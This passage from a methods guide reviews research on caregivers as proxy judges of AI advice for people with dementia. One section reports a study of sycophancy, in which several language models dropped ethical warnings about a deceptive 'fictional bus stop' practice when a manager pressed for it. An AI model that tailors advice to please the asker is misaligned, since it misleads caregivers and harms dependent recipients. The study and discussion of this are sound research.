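A question's topic also affects the answer. Elliott, Beckett and colleagues (2008), in *How Do Proxy Responses and Proxy-Assisted Responses Differ*, analysed a 2001 national survey in which 110,215 people on Medicare, the US public health insurance mainly for people over 65, reported on their health care. The survey had 23 fairly objective items about the care and four overall ratings. Proxies' overall ratings were on average 0.21 standard deviations less positive than those of similar people who answered for themselves. The differences were smaller on the specific items.

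On the ten-point scale in the example above, 0.21 standard deviations would be about 0.4 points. That is small for one person, but two versions of an assistant may differ by no more than that. If caregivers rated one version and recipients the other, that difference alone could make the comparison wrong.

Elliott and colleagues could not compare a proxy's rating with the same person's own, because each person in the survey either answered or had a proxy. They instead gave more weight to self-reporting people who resembled those with proxies. Such weighting can only balance the characteristics that a survey records. If people with proxies had worse experiences for some unrecorded reason, part of the 0.21 would reflect worse care.

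In the same survey, spouses gave answers close to what the recipients would probably have said, so the choice of proxy can matter as much as the wording. When a helper only read the questions aloud, wrote down the answers or translated, the ratings still shifted in the same direction, by about half as much. Researchers therefore have good reason to record such help, as Towers and colleagues did in English care homes.

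Specific questions probably work better because they leave the proxy less to infer. *Proxy responses to ICECAP-A* describes interviews that Bailey and colleagues held at a British hospice, where people thought aloud as they filled in questionnaires. Health workers found the EQ-5D, which covers health and functioning, easier to answer for a patient than questionnaires about wider well-being, and they made fewer errors on it. *A Narrative Literature Review of Bias in Collecting Patient Reported Outcomes Measures* reports a similar pattern in a study by Lapin and colleagues. Patients and caregivers agreed more on physical function, disturbed sleep and how pain interfered with life than on anxiety, depression and thinking.

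In Lapin and colleagues' study, caregivers on average rated patients as worse off than the patients rated themselves, but 16 to 24% of caregivers rated them as better off. Adding a fixed amount to each rating therefore can't reliably correct an individual caregiver's answer, because it would move ratings that are already too high even further from the patient's own.

Specific questions can also miss what mattered. The daughter may correctly report that the tablet stayed in its box, and the researcher may conclude that all went well, even though the mother spent the morning afraid that she had harmed herself. Researchers therefore still have to ask about needs and feelings.

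Questions about needs produce a different kind of disagreement. Miranda-Castillo, Woods and Orrell (2013), in *The needs of people with dementia living at home*, used the Camberwell Assessment of Need for the Elderly (CANE), an interview that covers 24 areas of life. In each area, the interviewer records no need, a met need or an unmet need. The 125 people with dementia who could answer named an average of 6.58 needs each, 5.41 met and 1.17 unmet. The 125 caregivers named an average of 10.1 needs for the person they looked after, 7.94 met and 2.14 unmet. Another 27 people with dementia, who averaged 5.4 out of 30 on the MMSE, could not understand the questions.

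For 108 people, both the person and the caregiver answered, so their answers can be compared. The table gives the percentage of people and of caregivers who reported a met or unmet need in six of the areas.

| Area | Person with dementia: met / unmet | Caregiver: met / unmet |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines | 48 / 2 | 73 / 5 |
| Memory | 71 / 3 | 94 / 6 |
| Daytime activities | 19 / 13 | 32 / 43 |
| Company | 7 / 10 | 15 / 31 |
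| Psychological distress | 16 / 19 | 22 / 30 |
| Information | 9 / 12 | 22 / 11 |

People with dementia and their caregivers both rarely reported unmet needs with medicines, but they differed over whether there was a need at all. About half of the people with dementia reported none, compared with 22% of the caregivers. A likely reason is that good help is easy to overlook. If a daughter fills the pillbox every Sunday, her mother may sincerely say that she manages her tablets by herself. The daughter knows how much work that takes, so her answer on this point is probably more accurate.

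For company and daytime activities, though, caregivers were about three times as likely as people with dementia to report an unmet need, and an outsider can't easily tell who is right. A man who spends the afternoon at the window may lack something to do, or he may like it there. Across the whole study, people with dementia most often named psychological distress as an unmet need, while caregivers most often named daytime activities. A daughter asked only about needs she can see might not mention the one that troubles her mother most.

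Miranda-Castillo and colleagues nevertheless describe the agreement between the two sides as good, because of how they measured it. They first calculated kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.44 for medicines and 0.24 for daytime activities. They then divided each kappa by the highest value it could have reached, given how often each side gave each kind of answer. For medicines, the result was 94% of the possible maximum. But the division removes the effect of one side reporting more needs than the other, which is the difference a questioner most wants to know about. The professionals in the study agreed almost completely with the caregivers, but this is weak support for the caregivers' answers, because the professionals took those answers into account in their own ratings.

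The two-step form of the interview is still worth copying. According to *Identifying and Addressing Unmet Needs in Dementia* (Scharf, Michalowsky and colleagues, 2025), the interviewer first asks whether there is a need and, if so, whether it has been met. Without the first step, a mother who says "I'm fine with my tablets" and a daughter who says "she gets the help she needs" would appear to agree, although the mother thinks she needs no help and the daughter provides it every week.

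Scharf and colleagues' study of 417 people with dementia in Germany also contains a practice to avoid. In ten cases both the person and the caregiver had answered, and the researchers kept the caregiver's version because people with dementia often report fewer needs. Ten cases could hardly affect the results, but doing this as a general rule would mean assuming that whoever names more needs is right and discarding the answers that show where the two disagree.

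So far caregivers have mostly given more negative answers than patients, but they can be more positive when asked about overall satisfaction. Yamamoto and Usami (2026), in *Patient‐ and family‐reported satisfaction in child and adolescent psychiatric inpatient care*, surveyed patients aged 8 to 15 and their families after discharge from a Japanese psychiatric unit. On a scale from 1 ("not good at all") to 10 ("very good"), 51 family members rated the treatment 8.14 on average, and 26 patients rated it 6.27. A quarter of the family members gave the top score, compared with one patient.

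The answers were anonymous and nothing on the form linked a child to a parent, so the respondents were not paired. The difference could partly reflect who replied, since 85% of the invited families responded but only 43% of the patients. Yamamoto and Usami tried to recover some pairs from submission times and found ten cases in which a patient and a family member had replied within three minutes of each other. The family member gave the higher score in eight of these, the patient did in one, and the scores were equal in one. The two sets of scores were also almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.09, but ten probable pairs are far too few to establish that. The direction of the difference is probably real, and the better evidence for it is an earlier German study that Yamamoto and Usami cite. Parents in its full sample were generally more satisfied than their children, although its 815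 true pairs showed moderate agreement.

The wording helps explain why patients and families gave different ratings. Patients rated their own treatment, and families rated the child's treatment from their own point of view. Nobody asked the parents to predict what the child would say. A parent can be relieved that a child is safe and that the doctor explains things well, while the child thinks of ward rules and lost privacy. Yamamoto and Usami suggest a similar explanation but did not measure any of these factors. The ratings of individual professions fit this explanation only loosely. More family members than patients found the psychiatrists useful (98% against 69%), but fewer found the social workers useful (66% against 86%).

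A daughter's satisfaction with an AI assistant may likewise include her own relief. Proxies were less satisfied in the Medicare survey and families were more satisfied in the psychiatric unit, so there is no general rule for which way a caregiver's satisfaction will lean. A researcher who wants to know about the mother therefore has to mention her in the question.

The Japanese form offered the answer "had no opportunity to interact" next to the ratings of each profession, and any questionnaire for caregivers could do the same. Twelve of the 52 family members chose that answer for the social workers, and some of them would probably have guessed at a rating without it.

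### Four questions about the missed pill

The researcher can replace "Was the assistant helpful?" with four narrower questions. None of them covers whether the advice was correct, because a pharmacist should judge that. All four should allow "I don't know", and the researcher should record each question's exact wording next to the answer.

**"When you next looked in your mother's pillbox, which compartments still had a tablet in them?"** This question comes first because it is about something the daughter could see, and proxies' answers differ least from self-reports on specific matters. It also leaves little room for her opinion of the assistant to affect her answer. If the compartment for the missed night is full and the next one is empty, that fits the advice to skip one tablet and take the next at bedtime. If both are empty, her mother may have taken the late tablet. Because the daughter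 visits only twice a week, the researcher should also ask when she looked and offer "I didn't look" as an answer.

A researcher can ask a daughter, "Does your mother need help with her tablets? If she does, does the help she gets now work?" Asking in two steps separates disagreement about whether the mother needs help from disagreement about whether that need is met. On medicines, the pairs in the Camberwell study disagreed mainly about whether there was a need. The researcher should ask the mother the same two questions if she can answer them. If the mother says she needs no help and the daughter says she gets enough, the researcher should then find out who fills the pillbox. "The help she gets now" should include the daughter's own work, or the assistant may get credit for it.

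One way to word the question for a daughter is "In your own opinion, was your mother better off for asking the assistant that morning, worse off, or neither?" The first four words make clear that she should give her own view, which "Was the assistant helpful?" leaves unclear. Naming the mother and the morning makes it harder for the daughter to answer about her own relief or about the device in general. The question needs a follow-up, "What makes you say that?", because an answer of "better off" could rest on something she saw, something her mother told her or a general liking for gadgets.

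**"What do you think your mother would say about how the assistant's answer made her feel?"** The researcher needs this question only if the mother cannot answer it herself. A prediction of the mother's answer is more relevant here than the daughter's own opinion, but proxies tend to be less reliable about feelings. The question comes last so that the daughter gives her own view first, although the benefit of that order is unproven. The researcher should record the answer as a prediction, under the daughter's name. If the mother can answer on a better day, her own words replace the prediction. The researcher should still keep the prediction, because comparing the two answers is a rare chance to see how well the daughter predicts.

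## Choosing the caregiver

People other than the daughter could answer the four questions about the missed pill, such as a home-care nurse who sees the mother every week or a friend who rings her every evening. Other recipients live with a spouse, or in a care home with staff on duty day and night. In most research that compares these caregivers as judges, they rate quality of life in dementia, a much broader subject than one piece of advice. Those ratings can show whether each kind of caregiver tends to judge higher or lower, but not how well any of them would judge an AI assistant.

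### What each caregiver sees

| Caregiver | What they usually see | What they tend to compare the recipient with |
|---|---|---|
| Husband or wife | Most of the day and the night, if they live together | The person as they were recently, already ill |
| Adult child | Visits and phone calls, or whole days if they live together | The parent they knew before the illness |
| Friend | Visits and outings, rarely washing or dressing | Unknown |
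| Home-care nurse | Planned visits, mostly about health and medicines | Possibly other patients |
| Care-home staff | Washing, dressing, meals and distress, during their shifts | Other residents, or the standard of care |

What caregivers see varies from family to family, and research supports the comparisons in the last column only for relatives and care-home staff. *Comparing proxy rated quality of life of people living with dementia* (Robertson, Cooper and colleagues, 2019) reports 1,056 pairs of ratings from 86 English care homes, with one rating in each pair from a staff member and the other from a relative of the same resident. On a scale from 31 to 124, the median rating was 104 for staff and 101 for relatives. The difference is small, but 28% of relatives called the resident's quality of life poor overall, compared with 11% of staff. The two sets of ratings were only weakly correlated,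 at 0.35.

The researchers also interviewed 12 of the staff and 12 of the relatives about how they had chosen their ratings. Staff often equated good care with a good life. Relatives tended to separate the two, and they compared the present with what the person had lost. One niece said her uncle had no life at all compared with the man she used to know. Relatives who had come to terms with the illness gave higher ratings, such as a daughter who was surprised to see her mother dancing and singing with the carers.

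Spouses rated residents higher than children and other relatives did. Robertson and colleagues suggest that most spouses had lived with the person until the move and so compared the care home with a hard final period at home, whereas children compared it with more distant memories. They did not test this explanation. They also did not compare staff's or relatives' ratings with the residents' own, so the study shows that staff and relatives differ but not which group is closer to the resident's view.

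*Proxy responses to ICECAP-A* describes a Dutch study by Makai and colleagues, who found little agreement between staff and relatives. They suggested that staff compare a resident with other residents, while relatives compare the resident with how that person used to be. If so, a care worker and a daughter could watch the same woman ask an assistant what day it is and draw opposite conclusions. The care worker may think she is doing well because the man next door can't use the device at all. The daughter may think she is doing badly because she used to keep the accounts of a family business.

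Relatives have usually known the person longer, but staff may now see them much more often. In *Quality of Life of Nursing Home Residents with Dementia*, a German study of 95 residents, the staff who gave the ratings had known the resident for 19 months on average. Family members visited 55% of the residents less than once a week and never visited 5%.

Very little is known about friends as proxy judges. In *Inter-rater agreement of the Quality of Life-Alzheimer's Disease (QoL-AD)*, Römhild, Fleischer and colleagues (2018) analysed ratings of 1,330 people with dementia in eight European countries, but only 12 of the 854 caregivers who rated someone living at home were friends. On a scale from 13 to 52, the gap between the caregiver's rating and the person's own was about 2.6 points smaller for friends than for husbands. With so few friends, though, the true difference could be anything from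 6.2 points smaller to 1 point larger.

### Who comes closest to the recipient's own answer

In the Japanese home-care study by Sakka and colleagues, nurses' ratings correlated more closely with the self-reports of people with dementia (0.351) than relatives' ratings did (0.236). The study covered 382 people with dementia, 248 family caregivers and 124 nurses. Both correlations are low. Squaring them shows that nurses' ratings shared about 12% of their variation with self-reports, and relatives' ratings about 6%.

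The people with dementia answered four simple questions about their mood and satisfaction, while nurses and relatives filled in a different scale with six items, so the correlations can't show whether nurses or relatives rated too low. With groups of this size, the difference between 0.351 and 0.236 could also be due to chance, as could the differences between types of relative. The correlation was 0.257 for spouses, 0.204 for sons and daughters and 0.217 for children-in-law. Only the correlation for children-in-law was not statistically significant, even though it was slightly higher than the one for sons and daughters. This is probably because the study included fewer in-laws.

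In an English study, by contrast, relatives' scores correlated more strongly with residents' own scores than staff scores did. Griffiths, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring self-report and proxy-report quality-of-life measures for people living with dementia*, recruited 726 residents from 50 care homes. Every resident had a staff proxy, usually their key worker, and 197 also had a relative or friend who visited at least once a fortnight. Here all three groups answered the same questionnaire, the EQ-5D-5L, although only 377 residents completed any measure themselves. The correlation with residents' own scores was 0.45 for relatives (81 pairs) and 0.18 for staff (377 pairs).

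Staff and relatives both rated residents' quality of life well below the residents' own ratings. Where both residents and staff had answered, residents gave an average of 0.78 and staff gave 0.53. In the smaller set of residents with a relative's rating, residents gave an average of 0.69 and relatives gave 0.41. On individual answers, agreement with residents beyond chance was poor for both staff (a kappa of 0.12) and relatives (0.17). Staff and relatives agreed more with each other (0.32) than with the residents.

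The separate questions show where the three groups parted. The table gives the percentage who reported no problems.

| Area | Residents | Relatives | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-care | 76 | 10 | 14 |
| Usual activities | 81 | 25 | 64 |
| Mobility | 66 | 19 | 37 |
| Pain or discomfort | 72 | 46 | 72 |
| Anxiety or depression | 73 | 46 | 69 |

Staff reported pain and anxiety at almost the same rates as residents did, but staff rated all 726 residents, including those too ill to answer, so the similar rates are weak evidence that staff judged any one resident accurately. Relatives and staff both disagreed with the residents about washing and dressing. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that residents may be embarrassed to admit needing help, and that staff may overstate the need because a busy care worker may dress a resident who could have managed alone with more time.

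The English study can't compare spouses with children because too few relatives said which they were. It also can't show whether staff or relatives were more accurate, and Griffiths and colleagues decline to say that either was.

In the European data, care-home staff rated residents on average 1 point lower than the residents rated themselves, while family caregivers at home rated people 4.7 points lower. But staff gave all the ratings in care homes and families gave all the ratings at home, so either the rater or the setting could explain the difference. Römhild and colleagues cite a Taiwanese study in which relatives gave the ratings in both settings and the gap was smaller at home. That makes the setting a less likely explanation, though it is only one study from another health system. Even staff ratings were unreliable for individual residents, with limits of agreement from 13.4 points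 below the resident's own rating to 11.4 points above it.

Robertson, Cooper and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy rated quality of life of care home residents with dementia*, pooled four earlier studies in which staff and relatives rated the same 1,290 residents. The standardized mean difference between the two groups' ratings was 0.06, which is close to zero. Towers and colleagues mention advice that staff rather than relatives should complete the ICECAP-O, a wellbeing questionnaire, until there is more evidence. The studies above don't support that as a general rule. Nurses were better proxies in Japanese homes and relatives were better in English care homes, so what a caregiver has seen is a better reason to choose them than their job or family tie.

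Engel and colleagues found that ratings shift with the perspective proxies are asked to take, so comparisons between caregivers are fair only if all of them get the same instruction. Spouses did well as proxies in the American Medicare survey.

### How much a caregiver's own life affects the rating

A caregiver may project their own quality of life onto the recipient. *Quality of life in dementia*, a 2013 study by Arons and colleagues, looked for this in 175 pairs of people with dementia and their caregivers. Caregivers rated their own health from 0 to 100 and, in their own opinion, the patient's. The two ratings correlated at 0.25 at the start, 0.43 after six months and 0.20 after a year. On the EQ-5D questions, which cover specific problems such as walking and pain, the correlations were 0.11 to 0.13 and not statistically significant.

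The researchers then tested which caregiver characteristics predicted the rating. Caregivers who rated their own life overall one step higher, for example "good" instead of "fair", rated the patient 5.8 points higher out of 100. Each additional year of the caregiver's age added 0.19 points, so a wife of 80 would rate her husband nearly 6 points higher than a daughter of 50 would. Unexpectedly, each step up in the caregiver's finances went with a rating 5.5 points lower. The model tested 15 characteristics at once, so this result in particular needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

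Shared hardship is another possible explanation besides projection. If a man with dementia sleeps badly, his wife sleeps badly too, and she may report correctly that both their lives have got worse. Arons and colleagues did not include the patients' self-ratings in the model, so they could not rule this out.

*Disease severity accounts for minimal variance of quality of life* (Farina, King and colleagues, 2020) provides better evidence on this point, from 307 pairs in England. Caregivers' ratings of the person with dementia on the DEMQOL-Proxy questionnaire correlated at 0.20 with the caregivers' own general health and 0.31 with their mental health. The self-ratings of people with dementia had no reliable link with either. If caregivers' ratings reflected only a hard life that both people shared, the self-ratings should have shown some of the same pattern. The comparison is imperfect because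 people with severe dementia did not rate themselves. The caregivers' answers to the EQ-5D about the person again showed no link to their own health, so projection seems to affect general judgments more than answers about specific problems.

People who don't know the recipient may project less. In *Proxy responses to ICECAP-A*, 62 members of the public rated the wellbeing of four invented people from written descriptions, and their ratings did not correlate with their own wellbeing. They still disagreed widely, so a judge with no personal tie to the recipient is not necessarily accurate.

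In the European data, caregivers with a higher burden, meaning more strain from looking after someone, had a wider gap between their rating and the person's own. Each extra point on a burden questionnaire scored from 0 to 88 widened the gap by 0.10 points. A caregiver's score would have to be 30 points higher, about twice the typical spread, to widen the gap by 3 points, the largest difference that Römhild and colleagues had decided in advance to accept. The estimate is somewhat unstable, because a second measure, of distress at the person's behaviour, seemed to narrow the gap in the same model. Römhild and colleagues attribute this to the strong overlap between the two measures, since each widened the gap when analysed alone.

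Low mood has a less consistent effect. Farina and colleagues' correlation of 0.31 suggests a moderate one. But in the European data, caregivers' scores on a psychological distress questionnaire made practically no difference. In the study by Arons and colleagues, each step in the caregiver's mood changed the rating by 0.2 points out of 100.

The evidence on paid staff is more worrying. The 2017 review by Robertson and colleagues includes an Australian study in which staff distress was associated with much lower staff ratings of residents (a coefficient of −10.5). Relatives' ratings were also lower (−4.6), so part of the effect probably reflects residents who really were worse off. The rest may be bias, but the uncertainty ranges of the two estimates overlap. The review also links lower staff ratings to burnout and to the number of days a nurse had worked before giving the rating.

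Too little contact is the most obvious reason to doubt a caregiver, but it has the least evidence behind it. In one study in the 2017 review, nurses with primary responsibility for a resident agreed with that resident significantly more than other nurses did, but the reviewers considered the study lower quality. Griffiths and colleagues looked for another proxy if the first had spent no time with the resident during the period in question, but they did not estimate the effect of contact.

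Together, these influences explain only a small part of the ratings. The caregiver's characteristics accounted for less than 10% of the variation in the model by Arons and colleagues. The European model for people at home explained 8% of the variation in the gap, and the models in *Quality of life and factors affecting it in patients with Alzheimer's disease* explained 12% and 26%. Arons and colleagues propose correcting caregivers' ratings with a formula if other studies confirm their results, but a formula based on such weak relationships would leave most of the disagreement.

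*Gender-dependence of substituted judgment on quality of life in patients with dementia* reports that even when caregivers were asked to predict the patient's answer, their own characteristics affected the prediction, and did so differently for men and women.

### When the caregiver gains or loses from the assistant

A caregiver has a conflict of interest when they benefit from one answer over another. This is a separate problem from tiredness, which may lead a caregiver to misjudge even with no stake in the answer.

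Suppose the mother used to ring her daughter five times a day about her tablets and now asks the assistant instead. The daughter can work with fewer interruptions and says the assistant is a great help. Her mother may be getting better answers, or she may have rung mainly to hear her daughter's voice. Similarly, a wife may value an assistant that keeps her husband quiet in the evening, and a night worker in a care home may value one that reduces calls for help. In each case, the recipient may need less help or may have stopped asking for it.

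A caregiver's own interest can also bias her against the assistant. If the daughter had told her mother to take the late tablet and the assistant then said to skip it, the daughter may call the advice unhelpful because it contradicted her. British guidance supports the assistant on this point and Singaporean guidance supports the daughter, so her annoyance doesn't show which advice was right.

Paid staff also have a professional interest. *Scalability and internal consistency of the German version*, a study of a quality-of-life questionnaire for nursing homes, notes that the staff who rate residents are also responsible for their wellbeing and may give the answers that look best. One nurse in the English interviews by Robertson and colleagues found it upsetting to think that a resident did not have a good life, because she then wondered, "is it something I'm doing?" If a care home has bought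 an assistant, its staff may find it similarly upsetting to rate the assistant badly. Griffiths and colleagues add that trials of social and psychological support often can't hide from proxies who received the support, and trials of a talking device kept in plain view have the same problem.

When a caregiver has a stake in the outcome, someone should check their rating against something they have no stake in, such as the pillbox or a nurse's notes. The stake doesn't prove that the rating is wrong. A wife who sleeps through the night because her husband does has gained from the same improvement as he has.

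### Advice that pleases the caregiver

A caregiver's rating is even weaker evidence if the assistant adapts its advice to what the caregiver wants to hear, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Kolb (2026), in *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear*, tested it on a disputed practice in dementia care, the fictional bus stop. A care home puts up a bench and a bus sign where no bus will come, and residents who want to leave sit and wait there. This can calm people without drugs or locked doors, but it deceives them. Kolb adopts the position that the practice is acceptable only if it benefits a particular person, gentler and honest alternatives come first, and the main aim isn't to save staff time.

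Kolb asked four language models five versions of a question about bus stops, five times each, and collected 100 answers. The first version was neutral. In the second, a nursing professional asked for arguments on both sides. In the third, the nurse had heard that bus stops work well and asked whether that was true. In the fourth, the nurse described agitated residents and asked for a recommendation. In the fifth, an experienced ward manager said that her team and other homes were in favour of bus stops and asked for help introducing them. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 7, with one point for each ethical safeguard, such as mentioning the deception or calling for a decision about each individual.

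| Version of the question | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 7.0 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| Both sides | 6.4 | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 |
| "Is that true?" | 6.4 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| "Would you recommend it?" | 6.4 | 5.4 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Manager wants it | 4.0 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.2 |

Scores fell as the pressure rose, with correlations between −0.54 and −0.73. But most of the fall came with the last question, where the manager asks how to introduce bus stops rather than whether she should. A model that answered this question as asked would lose points even if social pressure had no effect on it. The third question is a cleaner test because it adds only a hint about the hoped-for answer, and there the drop was large only for Mistral Large. The study covers one practice. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the four models tested, gave the scores, and no human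 checked them. Kolb calls the findings preliminary and accepts that a model may sometimes have treated the user's claims as true rather than flattered the user.

Whatever the cause, the manager gets a plan for what she already wanted, with few of the warnings that a neutral question would have produced. She would probably call that helpful, though this is an inference, since no caregiver or resident rated the answers in the study. If she did, her rating would provide little evidence about the residents.

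An example with invented numbers shows how much evidence is lost. Suppose an assistant's advice benefits half of all recipients, and caregivers call it helpful in 80% of the cases where it benefits the recipient and 30% of the cases where it doesn't. When a caregiver calls the advice helpful, the chance that it benefited the recipient rises from 50% to 73%. If the assistant learns to agree with caregivers, the 30% may grow to 70% while the 80% stays the same. A caregiver's approval then raises the chance only to 53%, even though the caregivers are just as sincere.

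The problem is greatest when the caregiver is the one asking. In the missed-pill case, the mother asked for herself, and the assistant had no sign of what her daughter wanted. But the daughter might have written, "Mum gets muddled with her tablets, so I'm going to lock them away. How do I explain it to her?" An assistant that only helps with the wording may please the daughter, while her mother loses a task she could still manage with reminders. Developers also have reason to be careful about training on caregivers' ratings, which could make an assistant better at satisfying caregivers without making it any better for recipients. Kolb cites research that traces sycophancy partly to training on people's ratings, because people tend to prefer answers that match their expectations.

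### A short procedure

No study has tested the following steps on AI advice. They apply the findings above to it.

Before the first rating, the researcher should record:

- the caregiver's relationship to the recipient and whether they live together;
- how much time they have spent together since the advice, and whether the caregiver heard it;
- who put the question to the assistant, and in what words;
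- who chose, set up or pays for the assistant, and what the caregiver gains or loses from it;
- how the caregiver rates their own life and the strain of caring;
- for paid staff, whether they are the recipient's main carer and how many days in a row they have worked.

This takes a few minutes. Researchers who study staff ratings in depth may want to collect more. Gräske, Meyer and Wolf-Ostermann (2014), in *Quality of life ratings in dementia care*, also recorded nurses' burnout, life satisfaction, attitudes to dementia and empathy.

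The researcher should also ask a second person when the first has a clear interest in the answer, wrote the question to the assistant or missed the event. A second opinion is also useful when the question concerns feelings, or when someone may use the answer to decide whether to keep the assistant. The second person should see a different part of the recipient's life. For the mother, a home-care nurse would add more than a second daughter who visits on the same afternoons. Each person should answer alone, and the researcher should record their answers separately.

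Caregivers should usually be excluded from particular questions rather than altogether. A daughter who did not hear the conversation can't say whether her mother seemed to understand it, but she can still count her mother's tablets. A caregiver who has had no contact with the recipient since the advice should not rate its effects. Anyone whose job or income depends on the result, such as a manager who must show that buying the AI was worthwhile, should not rate them either.

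Strain or low mood alone is not a reason to exclude a caregiver. Their measured effects on relatives' ratings are mostly small. The most exhausted caregivers often look after the people who need the most help, so excluding these caregivers would remove those people from the results too.

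## Whether caregivers can recognise bad advice

Even a well-rested daughter who gains nothing from the assistant may call dangerous advice helpful because she doesn't know it is dangerous. Umucu, Solis and colleagues (2025) note in *Empathy by Design* that family caregivers know the person in their care deeply but face uncertainty when medical guidance is hard to get or too technical. The daughter knows that her mother can't open a child-proof bottle, which a pharmacist can't see from the prescription, but she needs the pharmacist's knowledge to judge how late her mother can safely take a tablet.

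The same goes for legal and financial advice. The daughter may know that her mother leaves official letters unopened for weeks without knowing how many days the law allows for an appeal. She may also know that her mother would lie awake worrying about savings she couldn't withdraw, but not whether the charges on a savings plan are too high.

Even doctors can judge AI advice differently depending on their specialty. In *Evaluation of the reliability and risks of ChatGPT-4o*, general paediatricians rated the model's answers about children's coughs as more trustworthy, valuable and comprehensive than paediatric lung specialists did. The researchers suggest that the specialists, who see more complex cases, are more likely to notice omissions and oversimplifications. But the specialists may just have been stricter, and the ratings alone can't show which group was right.

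### Mistakes in the answer about the missed pill

Suppose the mother had asked about her tablet and a refused care allowance in the same conversation, and the assistant had made a mistake in one of its answers. The table gives six invented examples.

| Mistake | Could the daughter catch it? | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| It lists a drug that her mother stopped taking in spring | Yes, if she fills the pillbox | The current medicine list |
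| It tells her mother to drive to the pharmacy | Yes | Her mother no longer drives |
| It suggests a loud alarm at night | Yes | Sudden noises at night frighten her mother |
| It says she can take a late tablet up to 20 hours after the usual time | Probably not | Official guidance for that drug |
| It leaves out an interaction with a new medicine | Probably not | A complete medicine list and a pharmacist |
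| It gives the wrong deadline for appealing about the allowance | Only if she has the decision letter | The letter or a legal adviser |

The daughter can catch a mistake if she already knows the right answer. But she doesn't know how long the interval between doses should be, so "20 hours" sounds as plausible to her as "12 hours". Looking it up may not help either, because British guidance on her mother's tablet differs from Singaporean guidance. If she checked the Singaporean website, she would mark sound British advice as wrong.

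The missing drug interaction is even harder to notice, because nothing in the answer looks wrong. A pharmacist could warn about it, but only with a complete medicine list. The daughter may be the only person who knows about the herbal sleeping tablets from the supermarket, though some caregivers would not know about them.

Caregivers can also catch mistakes that matter, such as impractical advice. *RubRIX* (2026), which introduces a checklist of risks in AI answers to caregivers, lists such advice as one way an answer can do harm while scoring well on standard tests. An expert who read only the text would probably approve advice to drive to the pharmacy, since it suits most people.

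### Tests with right and wrong answers

To measure how well caregivers recognise bad advice, researchers would have to show them a mix of answers that experts had already judged correct or incorrect. They would then need to measure both the share of incorrect answers that caregivers flag and the share of correct answers that they flag by mistake. Suppose 10 of 20 answers contain a planted mistake. A caregiver who flags eight incorrect answers and seven correct ones is suspicious of most answers, whether or not they are correct. Another who flags five incorrect answers and one correct one catches fewer mistakes but is much better at telling good advice from bad.

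Nobody seems to have published a test of whether dementia caregivers or parents can recognise bad AI health advice, so their detection rates are unknown. *Empowering Informal Caregivers of Persons With Early-Stage Dementia by Large Language Models* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) still describes the risks of AI answers for dementia caregivers as underexplored. The closest studies mostly used models from before 2025 and are now mainly of historical interest.

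*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) comes closest to testing whether caregivers can recognise bad advice. Its participants rated doctors' answers and AI answers of high and low accuracy without knowing the source. They rated even the low-accuracy answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers, and were willing to act on them. High-accuracy answers did significantly better on most measures, so accuracy may have made some difference. The study covered the general public, not caregivers specifically, and it collected ratings rather than counting the mistakes participants caught.

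In *The critical need for expert oversight of ChatGPT*, Leslie-Miller, Simon and colleagues (2024) showed 116 parents texts on topics such as infant sleep training and nutrition. ChatGPT had written some of them and health professionals the others, and the parents didn't know which were which. In many cases they could not tell them apart, according to the University of Kansas article *ChatGPT needs expert supervision to help parents with children's health care information*. Where the ratings differed significantly, parents rated ChatGPT's texts as more trustworthy and accurate. The study didn't test whether parents could tell correct texts from incorrect ones, so their trust in ChatGPT's texts may have been justified.

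*ChatGPT as a mental health advisory service* describes a study by Kim and colleagues in which lay people found ChatGPT's answers to questions about sleep more empathetic and more helpful than those of sleep specialists. Professionals agreed about the empathy but found the specialists' answers more helpful. In *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, patients rated answers for empathy and usefulness, while physicians also rated them for correctness and potential harm. The physicians rated ChatGPT's answers better on all four measures than those from a web forum's human experts, so professionals do not always prefer answers written by people.

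Some studies recruited caregivers, but for other purposes. *The PDC30 Chatbot* tested whether family caregivers of people with dementia found a chatbot acceptable. In *Feasibility of a Large Language Model Chatbot to Support Parental Understanding* (Hunter, Thammasitboon and colleagues, 2026), 14 parents of children in intensive care talked for ten minutes with a chatbot built on GPT-4o that used their child's medical record. These parents might well notice a wrong fact about their child, which would be worth testing.

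Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be no easier to spot. *Catch the Patient, Not the AI* (2026) cites research on confident, well-phrased AI answers that could have caused harm, and warns that empathy and polish do not show whether an answer is reliable.

### Two studies of dementia-care advice

Two studies from 2026 deal directly with advice for dementia caregivers, but in neither did caregivers rate the answers.

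Goel, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Inform, Coach, Relate, Listen*, collected 5,000 questions that caregivers had posted online. They had three fairly small language models answer the questions both without a role and in four roles. "Inform" explains, "Coach" sets out concrete next steps, "Relate" offers understanding and reassurance, and "Listen" reflects the caregiver's feelings back without giving advice. Then 125 people from the general public, recruited through the website Prolific, rated a sample of the answers from 1 to 5, giving 1,113 sets of ratings.

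To measure risk, another language model, GPT-5-nano, used the RubRIX checklist to check the answers for warning signs such as inaccuracy, overconfidence and uncritical agreement. The table gives the overall rating for each role and the share of warning signs found in answers to questions in which people sought both information and emotional support.

| Role | Overall rating | Risk, GPT-4o-mini | Risk, Llama 3.1 8B | Risk, MedGemma 1.5 4B |
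|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coach | 3.81 | 0.110 | 0.150 | 0.244 |
| Inform | 3.79 | 0.069 | 0.148 | 0.095 |
| Relate | 3.59 | 0.072 | 0.097 | 0.133 |
| Listen | 3.10 | 0.097 | 0.083 | 0.274 |
| No role | 3.68 | 0.051 | 0.205 | 0.152 |

Goel and colleagues conclude that people find directive and informative answers more helpful and trustworthy even though these carry more risk. Their figures support this better for Coach than for Inform, which had the lowest risk with MedGemma. Listen had the highest risk with MedGemma and also the lowest rating, so the ratings matched the checklist in that case. They differed most clearly on safety, where participants rated Coach and Relate almost equally safe and trustworthy (4.03 and 4.02), although Coach showed more warning signs than Relate with all three models in the table.

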